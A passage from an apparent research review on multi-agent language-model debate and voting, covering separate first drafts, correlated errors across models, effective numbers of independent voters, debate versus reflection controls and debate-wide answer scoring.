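Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, changed how a turn-taking debate opens. In their usual protocol, the first agent proposes a solution and the next one can improve it or propose another. They noticed that agents often just improved the first solution. Their alternative, All-Agents Drafting, has every agent write its own solution in the first round, before the usual discussion begins.

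They tested it with three agents on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across seven decision rules. The paper's conclusion gives the gain as "up to 3.3%", but the detailed results show that this figure is the average.

The gain was largest under decision rules that had each agent vote for one answer or rank the answers. Majority consensus and approval voting, in which an agent can support several answers, showed no real improvement over the usual protocol. The other three rules fell in between.

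The size of the average gain is also uncertain. Kaesberg and colleagues list mean accuracies of 58.3% for the usual protocol and 62.8% with separate drafts, a difference of 4.5 points rather than 3.3.

Their second method, Collective Improvement, also begins with separate solutions, but agents then don't talk in turn, and each sees only the solutions from the previous round. This is close to the simultaneous protocol that Du and colleagues introduced. Collective Improvement raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

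The larger gain suggests that keeping agents separate within later rounds also helps. But Collective Improvement works only with voting, while the average for All-Agents Drafting also includes consensus rules, where separate drafts helped less. Restricted communication therefore cannot explain the whole gap between 3.3 and 7.4 points.

| Change to the debate | Similarity of final answers | Mean accuracy |
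|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Separate first drafts | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Separate drafts and restricted communication | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Prompts to be more critical | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Agents share reasoning but no final answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers, and answers were less similar in both protocols where agents drafted separately. But asking agents to be critical made their answers just as varied as Collective Improvement did, and the gain was only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help more when it comes from agents working separately than from telling them to object, although five averages on one set of questions are weak evidence.

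### The missing comparison

The Reddit debates, the experiments on speaking order and the tests of separate drafts show that earlier answers affect later ones. They provide much less evidence on whether hiding the first answers makes a panel more accurate. The Reddit debates included both hidden and visible first answers, but there was no answer key to check them against. The speaking-order experiment had a key but never hid earlier answers from every agent.

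All-Agents Drafting comes closest, because it has both an answer key and a first round that agents complete separately. But it also requires each agent to write a complete solution, whereas agents in the usual protocol may only edit an earlier one, so some of the gain could come from the extra work. Debates can also stop early under the consensus rules, so debates with the same number of agents may produce different numbers of responses.

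A clean test would change only whether agents can see earlier first answers. Both versions would use the same models, the same questions with known answers and the same number of first-round responses, and would tell each agent to solve the question on its own. In the visible version, the experimenters would rotate the speaking order. Frey and van de Rijt's experiment on sequential voting has this basic design, but its participants were people.

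Researchers have since run parts of this test. Hashemi and colleagues varied what agents could see while keeping the models and the number of decisions per agent the same, but they used tasks without right answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* has an answer key, but its vote, debate and reflection conditions all start from the same set of independent answers.

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, though on a different task. After a team of agents fails at a job, its members try to identify the component that caused the failure. Each agent first writes a private report on its own work and on any suspicious behaviour by others. In one condition, the agents then vote immediately, while in the other they read a summary of everyone's reports before voting. Both conditions use one voting call per agent, but the second has a longer prompt.

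The largest effect appeared in a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, where the experimenters planted one fault in each session, such as a news analyst that invented a corporate scandal.

| Model used for all agents | Correct, voting before reading reports | Correct, voting after | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.3% | 36.3% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.3% | 34.3% | 0% | 43% |
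| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.7% | 53.9% | 4% | 30% |

The sessions contained a conspicuous but harmless oddity, a data feed that reported company results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned it in their private reports, but when they voted alone they usually named the real fault. After reading that many others had noticed the oddity too, they also voted for the analyst who used the feed. That analyst then received as much support as the real culprit, and the panel often blamed the wrong agent.

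Unanimity also rose in the other six combinations of model and task, but accuracy did not change significantly in any of them. Shared reports can therefore be very harmful when they draw agents' attention to the same false lead, and make little difference when there is no false lead. In six of the nine combinations, individual votes were more often exactly right after the agents read the reports, but none of those six panels became significantly more accurate. Frey and van de Rijt found a similar pattern in people, whose individual votes improved while their majority decisions got worse.

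Even this experiment does not compare hidden with visible first answers, because in both conditions every agent wrote its own report before reading the others'. The result supports voting before the exchange, but it cannot show how the agents would have performed if they had seen the other reports before forming their own views. GPT's behaviour in the Reddit debates suggests that seeing them first could make a large difference for some models.

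## How much error do separately answering models share?

Researchers have measured how often separately answering models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. The figures for different models range from 0.07 to 0.87, partly because they are measures of different things.

### Three measures of shared error

On multiple-choice tests, researchers often take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option. With four options per question, models whose errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options would match on one in three of these questions. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the models would always match and the measure is useless.

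Studies of voting usually measure shared error by how strongly voters' correctness is correlated across questions. The formula for the effective number of voters uses this correlation. It rises when models fail on the same questions, whether or not they choose the same wrong option.

For numerical answers, researchers correlate the errors, so both size and direction matter. Two estimates that are both ten times too high count as more similar than one that is too high and one that is too low.

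Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong. The first two measures can then give opposite results:

| How the models fail | Questions both get wrong | Same wrong option when both err | Correlation of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with evenly spread errors | 4 | 33% | 0 |
| On the same questions, with evenly spread errors | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| On the same questions no more than by chance, but always with the same wrong option | 4 | 100% | 0 |

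The result of a vote depends on which wrong answers the models choose, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), this can happen on open-ended problems even when errors are substantially correlated.

One in three is also too low a baseline when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If 80% of errors fall on one option and 10% on each of the other two, two models answering independently will choose the same wrong option in 66% of the cases where both are wrong (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). A high rate of matching errors can therefore come from the questions as well as from similarities between the models.

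### Hundreds of models on the same questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards. They counted only joint errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
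| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

The chance level is lower on HuggingFace than on Helm because most HuggingFace questions have ten options. All pairs of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance level for their dataset.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how the rate varies with the features of a pair of models. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. The rate rose by 5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy raised the rate from about 60% to 74%. Some of that rise may reflect similar designs, because the researchers lacked consistent architecture data for Helm.

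Accurate models' wrong answers may also match more often because these models fail only on the hardest questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting or the answer key may be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike and ignores differences in difficulty.

Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

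They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. However, if the human rating of a résumé is too low, every model's rating looks too high, which counts as shared error.

Models also share errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of such a correlation comes from events that nobody could predict. For example, two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical whichever way it landed.

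### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions, without web access or other tools. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This may not be the same measure as Kim and colleagues' 60%. It could be a rate for pairs of models, or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. On the second reading, the baseline for two failing models that choose at random is 67%, not one in three, because they match a third of the time, which gives a share of 100%, and otherwise split, which gives 50%.

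A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an average of 74.6% across the models. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help holds for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models.

Still, the vote was far less accurate than it would have been if the models had made independent errors. In that case, given their individual accuracies, a majority would have been right on at least 98% of questions.

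At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but random guessing among four options would be expected to give 98.7% (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the panel collectively "knows" the answer, but it does not show that a better way of combining the answers could have recovered the right ones.

Some of the shared errors come from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions depend on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another has an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

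Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that ability matters more than developer, but the comparison also counts questions that both models answered correctly. Claude Opus and Gemini were accurate enough that they had to agree on at least 77% of questions, even if they never made the same mistake.

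### Estimates from small models

A Fermi question concerns a quantity that people can only estimate, usually by multiplying rough guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models, before any communication. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2, and split each error into three parts:

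error = model's overall bias + model's additional error on this question + variation in this answer

Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces only the last part of the error. On any one question, different agents' variations were almost uncorrelated, as expected when agents answer separately. Across questions, their errors were strongly correlated because the second part was large.

| Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Independent answers that 30 are worth |
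|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. For the median model, this tendency explained only 17% of the variation in average error from question to question, so the models shared other errors too.

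Fortuna and Bertalanič checked whether a faulty answer key could explain the correlation. They flagged the 29 of 529 questions on which the models broadly agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the value for four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause. The check could not detect smaller mistakes in the key, or mistakes on questions where the models disagreed.

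### Models from different developers

The drop in correlation from 0.906 to 0.591 suggests that mixing models should reduce error, and it did slightly. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and found 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. The mixed team was not reliably better than a team made up only of its best member. They also tried all 4,928 combinations of two to five of the 15 models, and none significantly beat a team made up only of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

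Choosing models from different families barely reduced the correlation between their errors in this study. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.833 within a family and 0.825 between families.

Stronger models show a similar pattern when they judge which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Six frontier judges counted as about 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but panels that mixed the two did not always vote more accurately. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families counted as about 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and no way of weighting their votes raised that number to three.

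Models can also be mixed within a debate. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested Heter-MAD (heterogeneous multi-agent debate), which picks a model at random each time an agent has to respond. They added this step to four debate methods, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama3.1-70b, and tested them on nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT only | Llama only | Mixed |
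|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' protocol | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing two models improved every method, but they compare the mixed panel with the average of the two models. Compared with using only the better model, mixing clearly improved two methods, made almost no difference to ChatEval and made AgentVerse worse. Even with Du and colleagues' protocol, the mixed panel beat the better single-model panel on only four of the nine benchmarks.

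The mixed panel's gains came mainly from questions that a debate among copies of one model solved and a debate among copies of the other did not. When both single-model debates failed, the mixed panel usually failed too.

A simpler method did about as well. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer each question several times, with an instruction to think step by step, and took a vote. On the seven benchmarks where they could do this, the vote averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the mixed version of Du and colleagues' protocol. Some of the vote's success may come from the step-by-step instruction, which that protocol did not include.

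### Personas, prompts and temperature

Designers often want variety without paying for several models, so they give copies of one model different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested on competition mathematics whether strategies such as trying small cases first or working backwards would make voters' errors less correlated. The strategies did not, and the model's ability mattered far more.

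Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar with a panel of five different models. They gave each agent one of five methods, such as comparing the quantity with a known one or setting upper and lower limits. Error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six prompt changes.

Improving the prompt that all agents share may reduce error more than giving each agent a different prompt. Six of the models in the Fermi study were run with both an original prompt and a revised one, which added instructions to break the quantity into factors and track the units. Their average error was about 8% lower with the revised prompt.

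Raising the temperature also produces variety, but most of that variety does not help reduce a team's error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the answers still centred on nearly the same wrong values, and the team's error changed by about 1% at most.

### Different information and tools

Voting cannot supply missing evidence, such as the resolution left out of the Colombian prompts. An agent that had the resolution could answer from it, but it would still have to persuade the other agents, or the program would have to give that agent's answer more weight.

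Tools do not help if the mistake is in a step they don't handle. In one test, Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors of an estimate and used a calculator to multiply them. The share of answers that were more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had chosen bad factors, and a product of several bad factors can be further from the truth than a single guess. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, made the estimates even worse.

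Every agent in that test received the same calculator instructions and the same list, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of giving agents different information. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention retrieving facts specific to each question as an untested option.

### Choosing panel members by their joint errors

A designer who has questions with known answers can use a program to pick models that work well together. Turkmen and colleagues describe joint errors with a Gaussian copula, the same set of assumptions that gave their error floor. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score for every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The model's error rate sets the threshold, and the correlations between scores determine how often models err together.

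Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are instead wrong on 8.7%, the correlation between the hidden scores in a copula model is 0.5, while the ordinary correlation between their right and wrong answers is 0.29. A correlation from a copula therefore looks higher than one calculated directly from the same answers.

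On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found hidden correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. Whether models shared a developer mattered more here than in the Fermi study.

The selection itself uses counts from the labelled questions:

1. The program starts with the model whose answers reveal most about the right answer.
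2. It adds the model that reveals most beyond what the chosen models' answers already show. The technical name for this quantity is conditional mutual information.
3. It repeats the second step until the panel reaches the size the designer can afford.
4. For a new question, it looks up the panel's pattern of yes and no answers and returns the answer that was most often right for that pattern.

With five models, this method was wrong on 16.3% of the medical test questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, with six models, the error rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. The gain over a single model was also small. In individual runs, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions and GPT-4.1 on 15.0% of the MMLU questions.

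Larger panels did worse, and the error rose to about 17.1% with all thirteen models. This was partly because the program had too little data. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of yes and no, and the program had only 8,000 labelled MMLU statements to learn from. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers, and a designer would need new labelled data for a different kind of task.

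### When a less accurate model helps

Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that penalised any overlap between the models' answers. On the medical questions, the rule's third choice was GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 66.8% of the time, and the rule's error levelled off at around 17.3%. Their own method's third choice was Qwen3-235b, which added a new model family and was right 77.4% of the time.

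Adding weaker models can make a panel less accurate than its strongest member. Suppose a strong model and two weaker ones decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The weaker models change the result only when they agree with each other against the strong one. They help if they correct its wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones. If errors are independent and the strong model is right 90% of the time, two equally accurate partners each need to be right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, the panel is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong model alone.

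For numerical estimates, the limit depends on correlation. If two models have typical errors s₁ and s₂, no overall bias and an error correlation of ρ, then

squared error of their average = (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

The average beats the better model only if this is less than s₁². The table shows how much larger the weaker model's typical error can be before including that model stops helping. The last column assumes that the program has both error sizes and the correlation, and can use them to set the best weights.

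| Correlation of errors | Limit with equal weights | Limit with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% larger | none |
| 0.3 | 46% larger | 233% larger |
| 0.6 | 23% larger | 67% larger |
| 0.9 | 5% larger | 11% larger |

In the Fermi study, the models' individual accuracy predicted the error of five-model mixtures with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between the models' errors predicted almost nothing. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulated job market. Firms hired the best-rated applicants when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

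### How far mixing can replace independence

On current evidence, mixing models provides only a small part of the benefit that independent errors would. It is most useful when several models are about equally accurate, or when nobody knows which is best for the task. In the Colombian study, the vote would usually have done better than one of the 15 models picked at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone did better than the vote, but someone would have needed enough labelled questions to identify it.

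The evidence has large gaps. The Fermi study covered only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, with their reasoning modes switched off, and longer reasoning might change which errors they share. Kim and colleagues' data come from 2025 or earlier. The Colombian study included newer models, such as GPT-5.4, but tested them on legal knowledge without tools, and developers have since released stronger models.

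Most of these tests also limit answers to fixed options or single numbers. They don't show how much error models share when writing long proofs, building software or searching for their own evidence, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

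## What discussion does to accuracy and to the meaning of agreement

Agents share many errors even when they answer separately. Discussion can correct an error that only some of them made, or it can spread that error to the rest. In both cases the agents agree more than they did at the start, so agreement alone doesn't show which happened.

### Peers or a second attempt?

When an agent changes its answer in a debate, the cause may be the other agents' responses or simply the second attempt. A reflection control separates these two causes by having the agents revise alone.

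Suppose a vote on the first answers is right on 70 of 100 questions, a vote after debate on 76, and a vote after each agent reflects alone on 75. Debate gained six questions, but reflection alone gained five. If reflection had instead lowered the score to 66, debate would have beaten it by ten questions while still gaining only six over the first vote. Experimenters therefore need to compare debate with reflection to see what the peers contributed, and with the first vote to see whether the panel should have stopped there.

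Reflection is an imperfect control for debate because a debate prompt is much longer. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) adds a second control, in which agents read reasoning that other agents wrote about unrelated problems. If debate does no better than this second control, its benefit can't come from what the peers wrote about the question.

### Slightly better answers, more unanimous mistakes

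*Who Convinced Whom?* compares debate with reflection and with the first vote. Its 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety (for example, whether to help with a harmful request), and 1,700 of them have a reference answer. Each panel had three copies of a single open model with 8 to 10 billion parameters. The copies answered separately and then either debated or reflected for three rounds.

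| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate compared with first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Panels going from 2–1 to unanimity that kept the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The first two rows leave out numerical questions and any question on which the program could not read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as wrong would have put the vote at a disadvantage and raised debate's lead to about three points.

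The average gains are small, but accuracy changed more within individual categories, rising in some and falling in others. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. Qwen's gain came mainly from one category, reasoning within academic disciplines, where debate beat the vote by 15 points. In the other categories, debate made no difference or lowered accuracy.

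Debate was clearly more accurate than reflection only for Llama, and that was because Llama's accuracy fell when it revised alone. The differences for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive.

Every model's panels were unanimously wrong more often after debate than after reflection. All three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after reflection and on 9.8% after debate. For Llama, the figures were 11.8% and 19.2%. Accuracy can improve at the same time, because a panel that moves from two-to-one for a wrong answer to three-to-nil was already wrong. But the move removes the dissenting vote that might have warned a user. After debate, Qwen's panels were wrong on 10.8% of questions, so about nine in ten of their errors were unanimous.

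Discussion mostly confirmed the first majority, as Estornell and Liu's model predicts for similar agents. But panels that kept the majority's answer were no more likely to end up right than panels that overturned it. Among the Qwen panels that moved from a 2–1 split to unanimity, 76% of those that ended right had kept the majority's answer, as had 76% of those that ended wrong. For Llama's panels, the figures were 64% and 80%, so they were more likely to end up right when they overturned the majority than when they confirmed it.

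### Three agents that count as one

*Who Convinced Whom?* also includes twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. Where the first answers had differed, three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debating, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of reflection instead of debate, three agents counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

This apparently severe loss follows almost by definition once the agents agree, because agents that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1 and so count as one voter. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating panels were unanimous on these questions, compared with about 36% of the reflecting panels.

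Suppose two panels each become unanimous on 100 disputed questions, but one is right on 90 and the other on 10. Both have an effective number of 1, so finding out whether discussion helped requires comparing the final answer with the first vote. In the three-round debates, the final answer was about as accurate as the first vote or slightly more accurate.

The effective number of independent votes still helps interpret the final count. A 3–0 vote after a long debate should carry about as much weight as a single vote, even if that vote is slightly more likely to be right than the majority before the debate.

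Agreement was also a somewhat less reliable sign of a right answer after debate than after reflection. Qwen's agents were unanimous on 99.3% of all 600 questions after twelve rounds of debate, and on 83.6% after reflection, which left about one question in six disputed. Of the questions with a reference answer, they got 13.7% unanimously wrong after debate and 8.8% after reflection. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but these figures suggest that a unanimous answer was wrong about 14% of the time after debate and about 11% after reflection.

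Extra rounds of debate had little effect. In 70% to 90% of the debating panels, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange. Little changed between rounds 6 and 11, although the agents wrote about eight million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### Changes that appear before any reasoning

Another test in *Who Convinced Whom?* may help explain why the panels converged so quickly. The experimenters took responses in which an agent had changed its answer and removed its written reasoning. They then made the model choose an option immediately after reading the prompt and checked whether the choice matched the answer it had eventually given.

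| Changed answers that the model already gave before writing any reasoning | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, roughly half to two thirds of the changes were predictable before the agent wrote anything. *Who Convinced Whom?* concludes that the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers often elaborates on a choice it has already made.

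The gap between debate and reflection may have a simpler cause. When an agent changes its answer in a debate, the new answer will often be in the prompt because another agent gave it, whereas a reflection prompt adds nothing that points to it. The agents also ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some changes under reflection were probably due to chance, and no early test could predict those.

One of the controls is also hard to interpret. When the experimenters put neutral filler before Qwen's forced answer, the gap stayed at 47 points. When they inserted Qwen's own reasoning about a different question, the gap shrank to less than 5 points. The debate figure fell only to 52.6%, while the reflection figure rose to 48.0%, so most of the narrowing came from reflection, where there were no peers. It isn't obvious why irrelevant reasoning should make changes during reflection easier to predict.

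The agent had already read its peers' arguments when it made an early choice, so an early choice doesn't show that it ignored them. The odds that Qwen chose a peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it saw only its peers' final answers, and by about 3.7 when it saw only their reasoning. This is evidence against the assumption in *Debate or Vote* that a message adds one to a count whatever else it contains. The comparison is imperfect, because reasoning often reveals its conclusion even without the final line.

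### Ten agents that did better alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna, who also ran the Fermi study, found that debate did worse than reflection. They used panels of ten copies of one small open model. The agents answered separately and then revised their answers twice, either alone (reflection), after reading the other nine agents' responses (debate), or after reading unrelated reasoning. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

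| Questions and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
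| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Reflection beat debate in all six rows, although neither of the Llama differences was statistically significant. Unrelated reasoning beat debate in five of the six. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reflection, mostly because every agent read the responses of so many others.

The first column is a single agent's attempt and the last three are votes of ten agents, so Qwen's rise from 25.6% to 61.0% could come from voting, revising or both. A vote on the ten agents' first answers, before any revision, would have separated the two effects.

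On the mathematics problems, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. Much of the loss in accuracy may come from long prompts confusing the model rather than from persuasion, because accuracy was 17 points lower with unrelated reasoning than with reflection. It fell by a further 11 points when the reasoning was relevant. Debate also reduced agreement among Ministral's agents. On average, 42.3% of them gave the panel's most common answer, compared with 55.2% after reflection. With Qwen on the same problems, debate raised agreement from 73.0% to 83.5%.

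The experiment may have put debate at a disadvantage because the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could remove the step that would have convinced a reader. Showing Qwen's agents two or four peers instead of nine did not make debate outperform reflection. Each row except Qwen on GSM-Hard rests on only 100 questions. The stated margins of error are about as narrow as 300 separate questions would give, which suggests that they were calculated as if three runs of the same questions were independent.

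The two studies with reflection controls had different results on whether discussion with peers lowers accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate was at least about as accurate as reflection. That study used smaller panels and newer versions of some models than the other, and it allowed much longer responses. Neither study found much gain from discussion among copies of a small model, compared with the first vote in one study and reflection in the other.

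### A task on which debate helped

The largest gains by far come from the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* Each player in a puzzle is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Each agent solves the whole puzzle alone before the group discusses it one player at a time.

| Puzzles solved completely | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
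|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Vote after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| Average agent before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |

The vote before debate is an unusually weak baseline because it was less accurate than the average agent. A plausible reason is that most of the teams mixed strong and weak models, so two weak agents could outvote a strong one that had solved the puzzle. Voting on each player separately can also combine parts of different solutions into one that doesn't work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the best agent persuading the others. But the average agent's own accuracy also more than doubled on the four-player puzzles, so the weak baseline doesn't explain all of the improvement.

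These figures compare answers before and after debate, not debate with reflection. Going through a puzzle player by player gives each agent many more chances to find its own mistakes, so agents might have improved a good deal by doing this without debate. The protocol also lets a stronger model, such as GPT-5, break ties.

Still, arguments should help with these puzzles, because a solution is easier to check than to find. In one four-player puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. An agent may struggle to find the roles, but once another agent proposes that Rachel and Violet are knights, the first agent can quickly confirm that their statements are true and Olivia's is false. Olivia is then the knave, which leaves Peter, the fourth player, as the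 spy.

Wrong majorities were hard to escape even here. Agents that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. These reversals were rare, but of all the changes the researchers tracked, they had the strongest link to final accuracy. After controlling for the agents' initial accuracy, debates also tended to end with more agents right when the first answers had no clear majority.

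### Arguing without changing the answer

Newer models may be less swayed by their peers than the small models in these experiments. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, on 50 opinion questions about political and social issues. Two or three agents answered separately and then replied to one another. The prompt for each reply set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone, and the agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

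Tone had a large effect on how much agreement the agents expressed but little effect on which option they chose. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent's last answer was the same option as its first.

Qian then privately told one agent to oppose the message it had received. The other agent changed its option in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate continued normally. Forced opposition did weaken Qwen's support for its earlier reasons. On a seven-point scale, Qwen rated its own earlier statement 5.5 after reading the opposing argument, compared with 6.8 after reading neutral filler. Inkling's rating barely changed.

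The questions have no right answers, so this stability could be good judgement or stubbornness. The agents also often agreed from the start. Under neutral instructions, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, which left them little reason to change. Qian's figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for split panels in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which always had a disagreement to settle.

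In two-agent debates, agents that strongly agreed with a peer's objection changed their answer in 55% to 100% of cases, though each figure comes from only 16 to 20 replies. In one example, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools so that they can raise more such points, but did not test this.

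### Counting every answer, not just the last

If discussion can replace a good first answer with a worse one, the final decision need not depend only on the last round. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, give every answer a score based on the whole debate:

1. **First answers.** Each agent's first answer earns 20 points.
2. **Kept answers.** After each later round, an agent that repeats its answer earns it more points. The amount is 20 divided by the number of rounds so far, counting the first, so it is 10 after one exchange.
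3. **Changed answers.** An agent that switches counts in favour of its new answer and against its old one. Changes carry more weight than repetition, but this weight also shrinks in later rounds.
4. **Decision.** The answer with the highest total wins.

If two agents first answer "yes" and one answers "no", "yes" leads 40 points to 20. If no agent changes its answer after one exchange, "yes" leads 60 to 30. The first answers still count toward the total even if the agents later change their answers.

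Giving extra weight to changed answers makes sense only if agents usually change their answers for good reasons, and debates that mostly confirm the first majority give little assurance that they do. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt in which they warned agents about possible adversaries and told them to change their answer only if it was clearly wrong. They tested the scoring and the prompt separately.

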